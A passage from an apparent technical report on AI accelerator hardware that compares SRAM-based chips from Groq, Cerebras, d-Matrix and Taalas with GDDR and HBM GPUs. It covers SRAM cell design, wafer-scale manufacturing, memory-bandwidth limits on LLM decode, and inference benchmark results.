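| **Nvidia B300** | 4NP, two dies of about 800 mm² | 288 GB HBM3E | 8,000 GB/s | about 4,500–5,000 | 2.3–2.5 | up to 1,400 W | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |

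## Chip designs that keep the model in on-chip SRAM

Groq and Cerebras build processors that hold a model's weights in SRAM on the die. SRAM takes up so much silicon that they have to spread a large model over many processors.

### How an SRAM cell stores a bit

A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. Four of them form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input, connected in a loop. The loop has two stable states, which represent 0 and 1, and keeps its state as long as it has power. The other two transistors are switches that connect the loop to a pair of wires when the chip reads or writes the bit.

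A DRAM cell is much simpler, with one transistor and a capacitor that holds a small charge. The charge leaks, so the chip must refresh every cell many times a second. Reading also drains the capacitor, so the chip must write the bit back afterward. An SRAM cell needs neither step because its transistors actively drive the wires. A read from a small block of SRAM takes about a nanosecond, compared with tens of nanoseconds for DRAM.

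On-chip SRAM gets most of its bandwidth from reading many small blocks at once. Cerebras's WSE-3 has 900,000 cores, each with about 49 kilobytes of SRAM. At 1.4 GHz, each core has to read only about 17 bytes per clock cycle for the whole wafer to reach 21 PB/s. Off-chip memory could not supply data at that rate, because all the data would have to cross the edge of the die.

An H100 can read its whole memory 42 times per second, Groq's newest chip 300,000 times, and the WSE-3 about 480,000 times.

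### The silicon area of one gigabyte

TSMC's densest 5 nm SRAM cell has an area of 0.021 square micrometres. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so its cells alone take up 168 mm², a fifth of an H100 die. The memory also needs circuits that select cells and amplify their signals. Splitting it into many small blocks increases bandwidth but requires more of these circuits per bit.

Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) estimate in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that SRAM takes up half of the WSE-3's 46,225 mm². The wafer holds 44 GB, so each gigabyte, including the extra circuits, would take about 525 mm², three times the area of the bare cells. The transistor count supports the estimate, since 44 GB at six transistors per bit requires 2.1 trillion transistors, about half of the wafer's 4 trillion.

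At the density given earlier for SK Hynix's HBM3, a gigabyte of DRAM takes up 50 mm², about a tenth as much as a gigabyte of SRAM. Logic wafers are also expensive. Xie and colleagues put the price of a 5 nm wafer at around $20,000, so the half of the wafer that holds the WSE-3's memory costs roughly $230 per gigabyte, compared with about $15 for HBM3E.

New manufacturing processes used to reduce the chip area that SRAM takes up, but they now help very little. The transistors in an SRAM cell are already close to the smallest a process can print, and tiny transistors vary more from one to the next. This variation is a problem because a cell needs well-matched transistors to hold its bit during a read and let it be overwritten during a write. Designers have also made logic circuits denser by rearranging them, but an SRAM cell has only six transistors, so there is little to rearrange.

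Cerebras's products show the slowdown. Its first wafer, on TSMC's 16 nm process, had 18 GB of SRAM. The second had 40 GB at 7 nm, but the third has only 44 GB at 5 nm, a gain of 10%, even though the number of logic transistors grew by about half. Xie and colleagues add that the SRAM cell in N3E, the most common version of TSMC's 3 nm process, is no smaller than at 5 nm, and they expect little improvement at 2 nm. A designer who wants more SRAM on a die of fixed size must therefore give up arithmetic units or stack a second piece of silicon on top.

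### Groq's compiler-scheduled design

Former Google engineers founded Groq in 2016. Its 2020 paper *Think Fast* describes the architecture of its chip. Most AI chips consist of many similar cores. Groq instead divided its chip into strips, called slices, that each do one kind of work (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *Nvidia*, 2026). Some slices store data, some multiply matrices, some do simple arithmetic on each number in a vector, and some rearrange data. Vectors of 320 bytes move horizontally from slice to slice, while instructions move vertically within each slice.

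Groq's design depends on predictable timing. The chip has no caches, and every read from its SRAM takes a fixed number of clock ticks. The compiler, the program that turns a model into machine instructions, can therefore calculate in advance where every vector will be at every tick. To multiply a vector by a matrix, it assigns the weights to particular memory slices, calculates how long the vector will take to reach the matrix slice, and schedules the reads so that the weights and the vector arrive together. In an ordinary processor, read times vary because a number may be in a nearby cache or in distant DRAM, so the hardware has to reorder work as it runs.

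Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Igor Arsovski, formerly Groq's chief architect and now a vice-president at Nvidia, on the newest version of the chip. It has no branch prediction or out-of-order execution, which take up much of the space in a conventional processor core. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), the chip's predictable schedule lets the system request current from its regulators before a burst of arithmetic, which reduces dips in voltage by 60%.

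One schedule can cover hundreds of Groq chips. A hardware protocol corrects for the slight drift between their clocks. Each chip passes on data for its neighbours as well as doing its own arithmetic. The network doesn't have the flow control that ordinary networks need to hold data back when a link is busy, because the compiler has already assigned each link to a transfer at each clock tick.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* compares the process to an assembly line. The compiler cuts the model into stages, usually along its layers, and gives each stage to a group of chips that permanently hold its weights. Each group applies its layers to a token's intermediate results, called activations, and sends the new activations to the next group. Each chip has so little memory that even a model with 31 billion parameters at 8 bits needs about 62 of the newest chips.

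Fixed schedules don't suit every workload. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) notes that Groq designed its architecture for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and later adapted it to language models. A mixture-of-experts model is even harder to schedule, because it chooses the experts for each token as it runs. Exchanges with GPUs, whose timing varies, also have to pass through a programmable chip that connects the two kinds of system.

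### From the first Groq chip to the LPX rack

GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on a 14 nm process that was already old when the design was finished in 2020. The chip had 230 MB of SRAM and performed 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.38 H100e. Groq could have it made and packaged in the United States, which was a selling point against competitors that depended on Taiwan for packaging and South Korea for HBM.

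Groq designed a second chip for Samsung's 4 nm process but never sold it. Patel and colleagues report that its connections to other chips could not reach the planned 112 Gbps, which made the design malfunction. The unsold chip probably explains why Nvidia calls the current one the third generation. More Than Moore had counted only one earlier product and suspected a failed design in between.

In December 2025 Nvidia reportedly paid Groq $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and hired most of its key engineers (SamMobile, 2026). Patel and colleagues consider the deal effectively an acquisition and say its structure avoided a lengthy antitrust review.

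The third chip, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), is also called the LP30. Nvidia lists it with 500 MB of SRAM, 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth, and 96 links to other chips at 112 Gbps each. SamMobile reports that it has 98 billion transistors and that Samsung makes it on SF4X, a version of its 4 nm process. Groq had finished the design before the deal, and Patel and colleagues found no contribution from Nvidia's engineers.

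Nvidia rates a tray of eight chips at 9.6 petaflops in FP8, or 1.2 petaflops per chip. It describes the matrix units as dense and lists no sparsity mode, so the figure can be compared with the H100's dense rate, which makes each chip worth 0.61 H100e. Each chip has about 45 times the bandwidth of an H100 and 1/160 of its memory capacity.

According to Patel and colleagues, the chip is a single die close to 858 mm², the largest size that lithography machines can print. With only one die and no HBM to connect, it doesn't need CoWoS or any other advanced packaging. If the die is 800 to 858 mm², the chip uses roughly 1,300 to 1,400 mm² of silicon per H100e. That is a little less than Nvidia's GDDR cards use, but more than 1.5 times what an H100 uses.

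Samsung manufactures the LPU, so its production doesn't use TSMC's logic wafers either. Patel and colleagues argue that TSMC's 3 nm capacity now limits production of other accelerators, and that Nvidia can make more LPUs without giving up any of its allocation there. An estimate of AI chip output based on TSMC's logic wafers would also miss these chips.

The LPX rack combines 256 LPUs, with a total of 128 GB of SRAM, 40 PB/s of memory bandwidth and 315 petaflops of FP8 compute. It provides about 159 H100e but has less than half the memory of one B300. Nvidia first showed a rack with 32 trays of eight chips. Patel and colleagues expected the production version to have 16 trays of 16, with half the chips on the underside of each board to shorten the wiring between them. By the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia said the rack was in full production.

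An LPX rack does contain some DRAM. Each of Nvidia's original trays could have up to 256 GB attached through programmable chips, and up to 128 GB more for the host processor. Patel and colleagues identify the first pool as DDR5, ordinary server memory. That pool can hold a KV cache if an operator wants the rack to run the whole decode stage, although Nvidia mainly intends the rack to work alongside Rubin GPUs, which use HBM.

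### How Cerebras makes one processor from a wafer

Cerebras avoids most of the links between chips by making each chip nearly the largest square that fits on a 300 mm wafer. Its WSE-3, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, has an area of 46,225 mm² (about 21.5 cm on each side), 44 GB of SRAM and 21 PB/s of memory bandwidth, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing in May (Cerebras, 2026).

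A lithography machine can't print Cerebras's wafer-scale chip in one exposure, so TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times in a 12 by 7 grid, as it would for ordinary dies. On an ordinary wafer, the narrow strips between the dies stay empty because a saw later cuts along them. Cerebras instead runs wires across the strips, joining the 84 areas into one continuous grid of cores. A core can pass data to its neighbours in the same way even when they are in different areas.

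Defects would make a processor this large impossible to manufacture if every part had to work. The simplest model of chip yield is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. Epoch AI's 60% yield for an 800 mm² Blackwell die implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. On the same assumption a wafer-sized chip would have around 30 defects, and fewer than one in a trillion would be perfect.

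Cerebras handles manufacturing defects by making its cores small and including spares. It puts 970,000 cores on each wafer and uses 900,000. A defect usually disables one core of about 0.05 mm², and the wiring sends data around it. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders a custom set of masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch, since wafers from the same batch tend to have similar flaws. The masks add to the cost, but nearly every wafer that TSMC delivers is good enough to use.

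Each usable wafer counts as one Cerebras processor, so wafer orders indicate the number of processors more directly than they do for GPUs.

### Power and cooling for a whole wafer

The WSE-3 draws about 25 kW, as much as eighteen B300s. Its transistors run at roughly 1 volt, so it needs a current of about 25,000 amperes. Sending that current in from the edges would waste much of the power as heat and leave the cores in the middle short of voltage. The CS-3, the system built around the WSE-3, therefore delivers power through the face of the wafer. Twelve supplies send it at 50 volts to twelve boards, each with a row of seven converters. These 84 converters match the 84 areas on the wafer and feed modules on the back of the wafer's circuit board, which reduce the voltage to 1 volt.

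A copper plate on the other side of the wafer removes the heat. Water flows through fine channels in the plate at about 100 litres a minute. Silicon, copper and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, and the mismatch across the 21.5 cm wafer could crack it. Cerebras therefore presses the polished plate against the silicon without fixing it in place, so the two can slide, and connects the wafer to its board through a flexible layer.

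The wafer also needs colder water than a GPU rack. Xie and colleagues give an inlet temperature of about 21°C for the CS-3, compared with up to 45°C for Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, so a Cerebras data centre has to run chillers more of the time. They estimated that the parts for a CS-3 and a separate memory server cost about $450,000 in early 2026, with the wafer accounting for less than 5% of that.

### Where the weights go when they exceed 44 GB

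At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B needs more than three times the SRAM of a WSE-3, so Cerebras splits its layers across four wafers, much as Groq divides a model among groups of chips. Each wafer keeps its layers in SRAM and passes activations to the next.

Cerebras has little choice about this arrangement, because a WSE-3 can exchange data with other hardware at only 150 GB/s. One Groq 3 LPU can send about eight times as much. At 150 GB/s, replacing all the data in the wafer's SRAM would take 0.3 seconds, far too long to repeat for every token. Sending the activations for one token in Llama 3 70B, a vector of 8,192 numbers or about 16 kilobytes, takes only 0.1 microseconds. The connection's latency, about 5 microseconds in the CS-3, adds much more time.

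The low external bandwidth results from how Cerebras prints the wafer. All 84 areas have to be identical, so Cerebras can't add extra connection circuits only to those at the edge. It would have to include them in every area, and most would sit in the middle of the wafer with nothing to connect to. They would also take space from cores and force on-wafer traffic to go around them.

Splitting a model into stages also increases the memory needed. With four wafers in a line, the operator must process about four groups of tokens at once, or some wafers will be idle. Each group has its own KV cache, and the caches share the SRAM with the weights. Cerebras supplies each CS-3 with a server holding 6 TB of DDR5 for KV caches that aren't in immediate use, but moving them back to SRAM takes several milliseconds.

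For training, Cerebras can instead keep the weights in an external memory system and send them to the wafer one layer at a time. The slow connection is then less of a problem, because the wafer applies each layer to a very large batch of tokens before it needs the next one.

### Dense speed and the CS-4

Cerebras advertises the WSE-3 at 125 petaflops in FP16, a 16-bit format. This figure assumes that the cores skip seven out of eight multiplications because they involve a zero. Unlike Nvidia's chips, Cerebras's cores can skip zeros wherever they occur, but a model whose weights and activations contain few zeros benefits little.

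Xie and colleagues divide the advertised figure by eight to get 15.6 dense petaflops, at either 16 or 8 bits. That makes a WSE-3 worth 7.9 H100e; the advertised figure would give 63. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* supports the lower figure. It lists the previous wafer at 7.5 petaflops in FP16, so 15.6 would mean the WSE-3 roughly doubled its speed. The article explains that Cerebras withheld the 7.5-petaflop figure for years because its processor compared poorly with GPUs per watt and per unit of area.

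With the yields used earlier for the B200, one wafer would still produce about 30 finished H100s, which together have nearly four times the peak speed of a WSE-3. If logic wafers became the scarce input, using them for Cerebras processors would reduce the world's total peak compute, though not necessarily the number of tokens it could produce at high speed.

Cerebras (2026) announced a faster system, the CS-4, in August. It has three WSE-3 Turbo wafers in one rack, each rated at 250 petaflops with 43.2 PB/s of memory bandwidth. Each wafer still has 44 GB of SRAM. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports The Register's conclusion that the Turbo is the existing design with its clock raised from about 1.4 to 2.8 GHz, which fits the exact doubling of compute and bandwidth.

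If the advertised speed again assumes a factor of eight, a Turbo wafer has a dense speed of about 31 petaflops, or 15.8 H100e, and the rack provides about 47 H100e. The rack has 132 GB of SRAM, close to the 128 GB in Nvidia's LPX. The CS-4 has about three times the LPX's memory bandwidth but less than a third of its dense 8-bit speed.

Doubling the clock speed required much more power. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts the rack's power at 125 to 135 kW, or 42 to 45 kW per wafer. According to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), the company moved the power converters to about half a millimetre from the wafer and removed the circuit board from the last part of the power path, which reduces power losses. Each wafer now has its own removable module with cooling and network connections.

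Cerebras claims that the CS-4 delivers up to ten times more throughput per watt than the CS-3. Xie and colleagues find at best a slight improvement in performance per watt, since speed and power have both roughly doubled. The two statements may measure different things. The CS-4 also doubles each wafer's external bandwidth and is easier to pair with other processors, which could increase the number of tokens served without changing the wafer's efficiency. These changes don't affect the wafer's peak speed, so Xie and colleagues' figure is better for converting electricity use into H100e.

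### Mixed designs from d-Matrix and Taalas

D-Matrix, a Californian start-up, combines SRAM with LPDDR. Its Corsair card has eight small dies, made on TSMC's 6 nm process and mounted on ordinary package substrates. Together, the dies hold 2 GB of SRAM with 150 TB/s of bandwidth, and the card has up to 256 GB of LPDDR5X with about 400 GB/s. D-Matrix puts the arithmetic circuits inside the SRAM blocks, so weights barely move before being multiplied. It rates the card at 2.4 dense petaflops at 8 bits, which is equivalent to 1.2 H100e.

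A model that fits in the SRAM of a group of Corsair cards can run at the SRAM's higher bandwidth. A larger model can use the cards' LPDDR, which is slower than the memory of an L40S.

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, goes further than SRAM designs by building the weights into the chip's wiring, in a form of read-only memory that is much denser than SRAM. Its first product, HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Taalas stores the model's 8 billion weights at 3 to 6 bits each, so they take up 3 to 6 GB on a single die of about 815 mm². The Groq 3 LPU, which is similar in size, holds 0.5 GB. HC1 also has some SRAM for the KV cache and for small adjustments to the model.

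To change the model, Taalas alters two of the chip's wiring layers and orders new wafers, which it expects to take about two months. A customer therefore has to be confident that a model will stay useful long enough to justify a dedicated production run. H100e is also a poor measure of HC1's compute, because each chip can run only one model.

### Specifications compared

The table gives speeds in dense 8-bit petaflops. The speeds for the CS-4 assume that Cerebras used the same sparsity factor as for the WSE-3.

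| Chip or system | Process | SRAM | SRAM bandwidth | 8-bit speed | H100e | Other memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Groq LPU | GlobalFoundries 14 nm | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 0.75 | 0.38 | none on the chip |
| Groq 3 LPU | Samsung 4 nm | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 1.2 | 0.61 | DDR5 on the tray |
| LPX rack, 256 LPUs | Samsung 4 nm | 128 GB | 40,000 TB/s | 315 | 159 | DDR5 on the trays |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC 5 nm | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 15.6 | 7.9 | DDR5 in a separate server |
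| CS-4 rack, three wafers | TSMC 5 nm | 132 GB | 129,600 TB/s | about 94 | about 47 | outside the wafers |
| d-Matrix Corsair card | TSMC 6 nm | 2 GB | 150 TB/s | 2.4 | 1.2 | up to 256 GB LPDDR5X |
| Taalas HC1 | TSMC 6 nm | small, for the KV cache | not comparable | not comparable | – | weights in the wiring |

### Successors with stacked DRAM or CoWoS

Nvidia plans two successors to the Groq 3 LPU. One, the LP35, is a small revision that adds the NVFP4 format and, according to Patel and colleagues, stays on Samsung's 4 nm process. It would still use no HBM.

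The LP40 is due in the same generation as Nvidia's Feynman GPUs. Patel and colleagues expect TSMC to make it on a 3 nm process and package it with CoWoS-R, a version of CoWoS whose shared wiring layer is made of polymer and copper. It would then fill the empty cell in the first section's table, for accelerators that use CoWoS without HBM, and a limit based on packaging would cover it even though one based on HBM would not.

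The LP40 may also have memory on top of the die. In March, Patel and colleagues described plans for DRAM from SK Hynix, attached by hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two pieces of silicon without solder. In May, Xie and colleagues wrote that the bonded layer would be SRAM. The choice affects supply because SRAM would require more logic wafers, while DRAM would come from one of the three companies that make nearly all HBM.

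Cerebras plans a new wafer for the CS-5 in 2027 and stacked DRAM for the CS-6 after that. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) suggests that the CS-6 wafer might have less SRAM and more arithmetic units, with the DRAM making up the lost capacity. Xie and colleagues doubt that stacking the DRAM will be easy. Manufacturers already bond whole wafers together and then cut them into chips, but nobody has done it for a processor that has to work as a single wafer. D-Matrix is also developing stacked DRAM for Raptor, the successor to Corsair.

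DRAM stacked directly on a processor isn't HBM in the usual sense, and Cerebras would not need CoWoS to attach it. Current estimates of AI compute based on HBM and CoWoS supply could therefore miss the CS-6, even though it would compete with HBM for DRAM wafers. To include such chips, an estimate would have to start from total DRAM supply and subtract what goes into phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

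## Calculations and benchmarks: what these chips can do in inference and training

The datasheet figures in the last two sections are enough to calculate how many chips a language model needs and how fast they could run it at best. Benchmarks show how far real systems fall short of that speed.

### Arithmetic intensity and the two limits on decode

Arithmetic intensity is the usual name for I in the roofline model, the number of operations per byte read. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Xie and colleagues give the intensity of multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix as

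2 × M × N × K ÷ ((M × K + K × N + M × N) × b)

where b is the number of bytes per number. In decode, the K × N matrix holds the model's weights and M is the number of users the chip serves together. The weights are so much larger than the other two matrices that the formula comes to about 2M ÷ b. At 8 bits, b is 1, so one user gives an intensity of about 2 and a hundred users give nearly 200. In prefill, M is the number of prompt tokens, which is often in the thousands.

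A chip's balance point is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits programs that do fewer operations per byte than the balance point, and arithmetic speed limits programs that do more. The RTX PRO 6000 has a balance point of about 600 operations per byte at 8 bits, so it would need a batch of around 300 users to keep its arithmetic units busy. A Groq 3 LPU would need a batch of four. Xie and colleagues put the WSE-3's balance point at 0.74, so arithmetic speed is the limit even for a single user.

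For chips limited by memory, two rules constrain decode:

- tokens per second for one user ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token
- weights + KV caches of all users ≤ memory capacity

Batching changes the first rule, because the chip reads the weights once per step for everyone. With W bytes of weights, C bytes of cache per user, B users and F operations per token,

time per step ≥ the larger of (W + B × C) ÷ bandwidth and B × F ÷ peak speed

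At first, each extra user adds little to the time, so total output rises almost in proportion to B. This stops when the caches outgrow the weights, the memory fills up, or arithmetic becomes the limit.

Speculative decoding partly gets around the limit on speed per user. A small draft model predicts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass over its weights. Tech Edition (2025) reports that this tripled throughput in one of Nvidia's tests. The ceilings below do not include it.

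### A 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of chip

The table uses LLaMA-3 70B with its weights and KV cache both at 8 bits. The weights take up 70 GB, and the KV cache for a user with 8,000 tokens of context adds 1.3 GB. Generating each new token takes about 161 billion operations, of which 21 billion go into comparing it with the context. The table assumes that cards and LPUs sharing the model read their parts at the same time, while wafers take turns. The last column gives the number of such users whose caches fit in memory alongside the weights.

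| Chip | Balance point (operations per byte) | Chips needed | Ceiling for one user (tokens/s) | Users that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40S | 850 | 2 | 24 | 19 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 600 | 1 | 22 | 19 |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra (LPDDR) | 1,600 | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 8 | 143 | 300,000 | 1 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 0.74 | 2 | 100,000 | 13 |
| **Nvidia B300 (HBM)** | 600 | 1 | 112 | 166 |

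A GDDR card can hold a model of this size and run it faster than most people read, but coding agents need more speed. Nvidia says today's popular agentic tools run at about 60 tokens per second. To reach that speed with this model, an RTX PRO 6000 would need both 4-bit weights and speculative decoding.

The difference in total output is larger. With 19 users, the RTX PRO 6000 reads 95 GB per step and produces at most about 320 tokens per second. A B300 with 166 users produces about 4,600, or 14 times as many, although its peak speed is only about five times higher. Both chips run out of memory long before arithmetic limits them, and they use about 5% and 16% of their peak speed, respectively. H100e therefore overstates the RTX PRO 6000's value for this job, relative to a B300, by a factor of about three. It is a much better guide to prefill, where the RTX PRO 6000 could process up to 6,900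 prompt tokens per second and a B300 about five times as many.

Slow links between cards also hurt prefill more than decode. In decode, two L40S cards exchange 16 KB at a time for one user. In prefill of an 8,000-token prompt, each exchange is 131 MB, and there are two per layer across 80 layers. At PCIe 4.0's 32 GB/s in each direction, these exchanges take 0.66 seconds, compared with at least 0.76 seconds for the arithmetic.

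No real system comes near the ceilings for SRAM chips, because reading the weights takes so little time that other delays take up most of the time per token. Tom's Hardware gives the delay between two Groq 3 LPUs as 350 nanoseconds. If the chips split every layer and exchange results twice per layer, the exchanges take at least 56 microseconds per token, which caps the speed at about 18,000 tokens per second. Passing data between two WSE-3 wafers and back adds about 10 microseconds per token, which halves their ceiling to roughly 50,000 tokens per second.

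### A trillion-parameter mixture of experts

A model about the size of the Chinese model Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters of which 32 billion are used for each token, needs 1,000 GB of memory at 8 bits. Generating a token for a single user requires reading only 32 GB of that. The chips can either hold different layers and read them in turn, or each hold part of every layer and read at the same time. The table ignores the KV cache.

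| Chip | Chips needed | Ceiling if they take turns (tokens/s) | Ceiling if they read together (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40S | 21 | 27 | 570 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 11 | 50 | 550 |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 8 | 17 | 140 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 2,000 (eight racks) | – | set by delays between chips |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 23 | about 8,000 | – |
| **Nvidia B300** | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |

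The right-hand figures for the GDDR cards are unrealistic. To reach 550 tokens per second in a model with about 60 layers, eleven cards would have to complete an exchange every 15 microseconds, over PCIe and probably between servers, with no time left for anything else. NVLink makes the B300's figure more plausible. The wafers' limit comes almost entirely from 23 transfers of about 5 microseconds each.

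Memory capacity is the main problem for SRAM designs. Xie and colleagues compare hardware for DeepSeek V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and find that the price of 24 CS-3 systems would buy five of Nvidia's GB300 racks. The 24 systems hold about 1 TB of SRAM in total. Each rack has 20 TB of HBM, which leaves more than 19 TB for KV caches after the model is loaded. The five racks also have more than four times the dense 8-bit speed of the CS-3 systems. They would serve far more users, though each user would get slower output than on the CS-3 systems.

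Long contexts make this worse. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of 96,300 tokens. Almost half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May. The largest model in full production on that service had 120 billion parameters, and Cerebras had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 there. Xie and colleagues still think wafers could become attractive for trillion-parameter models, because newer designs such as DeepSeek V4 have much smaller KV caches.

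### Speed per user and total throughput

Inference benchmarks measure interactivity and throughput. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* defines interactivity as the tokens per second that one user receives, and throughput as the tokens per second that each GPU produces for all users. Throughput largely determines the cost per token. An operator can trade one for the other by changing the batch size, so a result that reports only one can be very misleading.

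HBM chips lose much of their total throughput when they serve each user faster. When SemiAnalysis tested GB300 racks on Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, throughput per megawatt fell by about 80% from the slowest to the fastest of the three user speeds it compared. Some customers pay the higher prices that result. Xie and colleagues report that the fast version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much as the standard one for 2.5 times the speed, and that it accounted for 80% of their own firm's AI spending in April. Groq and Cerebras compete for customers who want this speed.

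A dollar buys less peak compute in SRAM chips than in HBM chips. According to Xie and colleagues, about $1 million could buy sixteen Nvidia GPUs in two servers, about fifty Groq 3 LPUs, or one wafer. Sixteen Blackwell GPUs provide at least 36 H100e, compared with about 30 for the LPUs and 8 for the wafer. Fifty LPUs have only 25 GB of memory, too little to run the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Benchmark results for GDDR cards

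MLPerf, the industry's standard set of tests, has few results for GDDR cards. The MLCommons consortium writes the rules, and manufacturers and server companies run the tests themselves. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* lists a system with four of Intel's Arc Pro B60 workstation cards at 3,009 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B. Eight H200s, which use HBM, reached 31,383, so each Intel card had about a fifth of an H200's throughput. This was an offline test, without a limit on response time. Wccftech considers the Intel cards much better value, though using a large number of them would add costs for servers, power and networking.

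HBM chips have improved quickly on a slightly less strict version of that test. In Soterra Labs' *MLPerf Results*, a copy of MLCommons data, the best H100 entry produced about 3,900 tokens per second per GPU, while most B200 entries produced 12,300 to 12,900. Blackwell chips such as the B200 gain from 4-bit arithmetic as well as more bandwidth.

In MLPerf Inference v6.0, from spring 2026, Lenovo entered a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards on Llama 2 70B, gpt-oss-120b and the speech-recognition model Whisper. QCT also entered an eight-card server, but its announcement gives no scores. For comparison, Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* reports 106,885 tokens per second for eight B300s on gpt-oss-120b, or about 13,400 each. Intel entered two newer GDDR cards, the Arc Pro B70 and B65, which The Decoder says are for workstations and edge systems.

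SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a benchmark with public code, has pages for nine Nvidia and AMD products, all with HBM. It includes the RTX PRO 6000 in some comparisons, but its *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* page has no result for the card at any of the three user speeds shown. The page lists hourly costs of $0.68 for the card and $1.17 for an H100, so the card would need 58% of an H100's throughput to match its cost per token. The card has 48% of the H100's bandwidth and 49% of its peak 8-bit speed, but 20% more memory and native 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. The two could easily cost about the same per token, with more recent HBM chips costing much less.

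GDDR cards do well on smaller models. CloudRift's *RTX 4090 vs RTX 5090 vs RTX PRO 6000*, a test by a company that rents out such cards, measured 8,425 tokens per second on an RTX PRO 6000 and 4,570 on an RTX 5090. At $1.29 an hour, the RTX PRO 6000 costs $0.043 per million tokens. According to VRLA Tech, the test used a 30-billion-parameter coding model compressed to 4 bits, with a context of 8,000 tokens. The professional card's larger memory, which allows bigger batches, is a better explanation for its lead than its architecture, which CloudRift credits, because the RTX 5090 has the same GB202 chip and nearly the same bandwidth.

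### Speed records for Groq, Cerebras and LPX

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, has published most of the independent speed measurements for SRAM chips. In May 2025 it measured eight Nvidia B200s, which use HBM, at 1,038 tokens per second for one user on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta. Groq's service, which ran on its 14 nm chip, reached just under 300, and Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at about 2,500 later that month. HBM chips can therefore beat an old SRAM design when an operator gives up throughput for speed per user. SemiAnalysis has since tested TileRT, software meant to give each user very high speeds on Nvidia GPUs.

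The first outside test of the Groq 3 LPX rack came out at Hot Chips in August 2026. Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, a dense model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context and measured a median of 3,431 output tokens per second. The next-fastest public service reached 870. Tom's Hardware reports that the median came from 50 requests sent one after another to a private endpoint. The other services ran on shared systems with many users, so the fourfold lead doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison.

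Nvidia ran the tested system in its own data centres. The speed was almost the same with 10,000 tokens of context, at 3,382 tokens per second. Nvidia attributes the speed to tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across many chips, and to the compiler's fixed schedule, which avoids most of the delay before each transfer. That delay matters little for large batches but would dominate with one user. LPX chips also start sending results once 320 bytes are ready, before the whole multiplication finishes.

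Nvidia's own tests gave higher figures with the same model. The median on a coding benchmark was 4,767 tokens per second, and a demonstration at the conference reached 10,996, a figure that Arsovski described on stage as self-reported.

A full rack has enough bandwidth to read Gemma 4 31B, at 8 bits per weight, more than a million times per second, so the measured speed is about 0.3% of the simple limit set by bandwidth. If the test occupied all 256 LPUs, each produced about 13 tokens per second. In October 2025, a single B200 exceeded 10,000 tokens per second on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, at 50 tokens per second per user, according to Tech Edition. The rack could produce much more in total with more users, but a test with one user doesn't measure how much more, or how far each user's speed would drop.

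Gemma 4 31B also suits the rack unusually well because it fits in about 62 LPUs. For much larger models, Nvidia has published a projection for a version of gpt-oss scaled up to 2 trillion parameters, running on LPX and Vera Rubin racks together. In its marketing, Nvidia projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for such a pair.

### How LPX and Cerebras share work with HBM chips

Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Inference Needs A Mix-And-Match Memory Strategy* argues that using one kind of GPU for both stages of inference wastes money, because the GPU's bandwidth goes unused in prefill and its arithmetic units sit idle in decode. The article recommends GDDR for prefill and HBM for decode, with Rubin CPX as its main example. Since Nvidia dropped the GDDR version, the important pairings have used HBM chips for prefill and SRAM-based chips for some or all of decode.

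Nvidia describes three ways of using LPX with Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The simplest is to let the GPUs process the prompt and send its KV cache to the LPX rack, which then carries out the whole decode stage. This works for models that fit in SRAM together with the cache. Nvidia's second method, attention-FFN disaggregation, is for bigger models. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which compares the current token with earlier ones in the KV cache, and a feed-forward part (FFN), which applies weights to that token alone. The two machines divide them as follows:

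1. The GPUs process the prompt and keep its KV cache in their own memory.
2. For each new token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer and send the result to the LPX rack.
3. The LPUs apply the feed-forward weights, which stay in SRAM, and send their result back.
4. The machines repeat steps 2 and 3 through the remaining layers until they have the next token.

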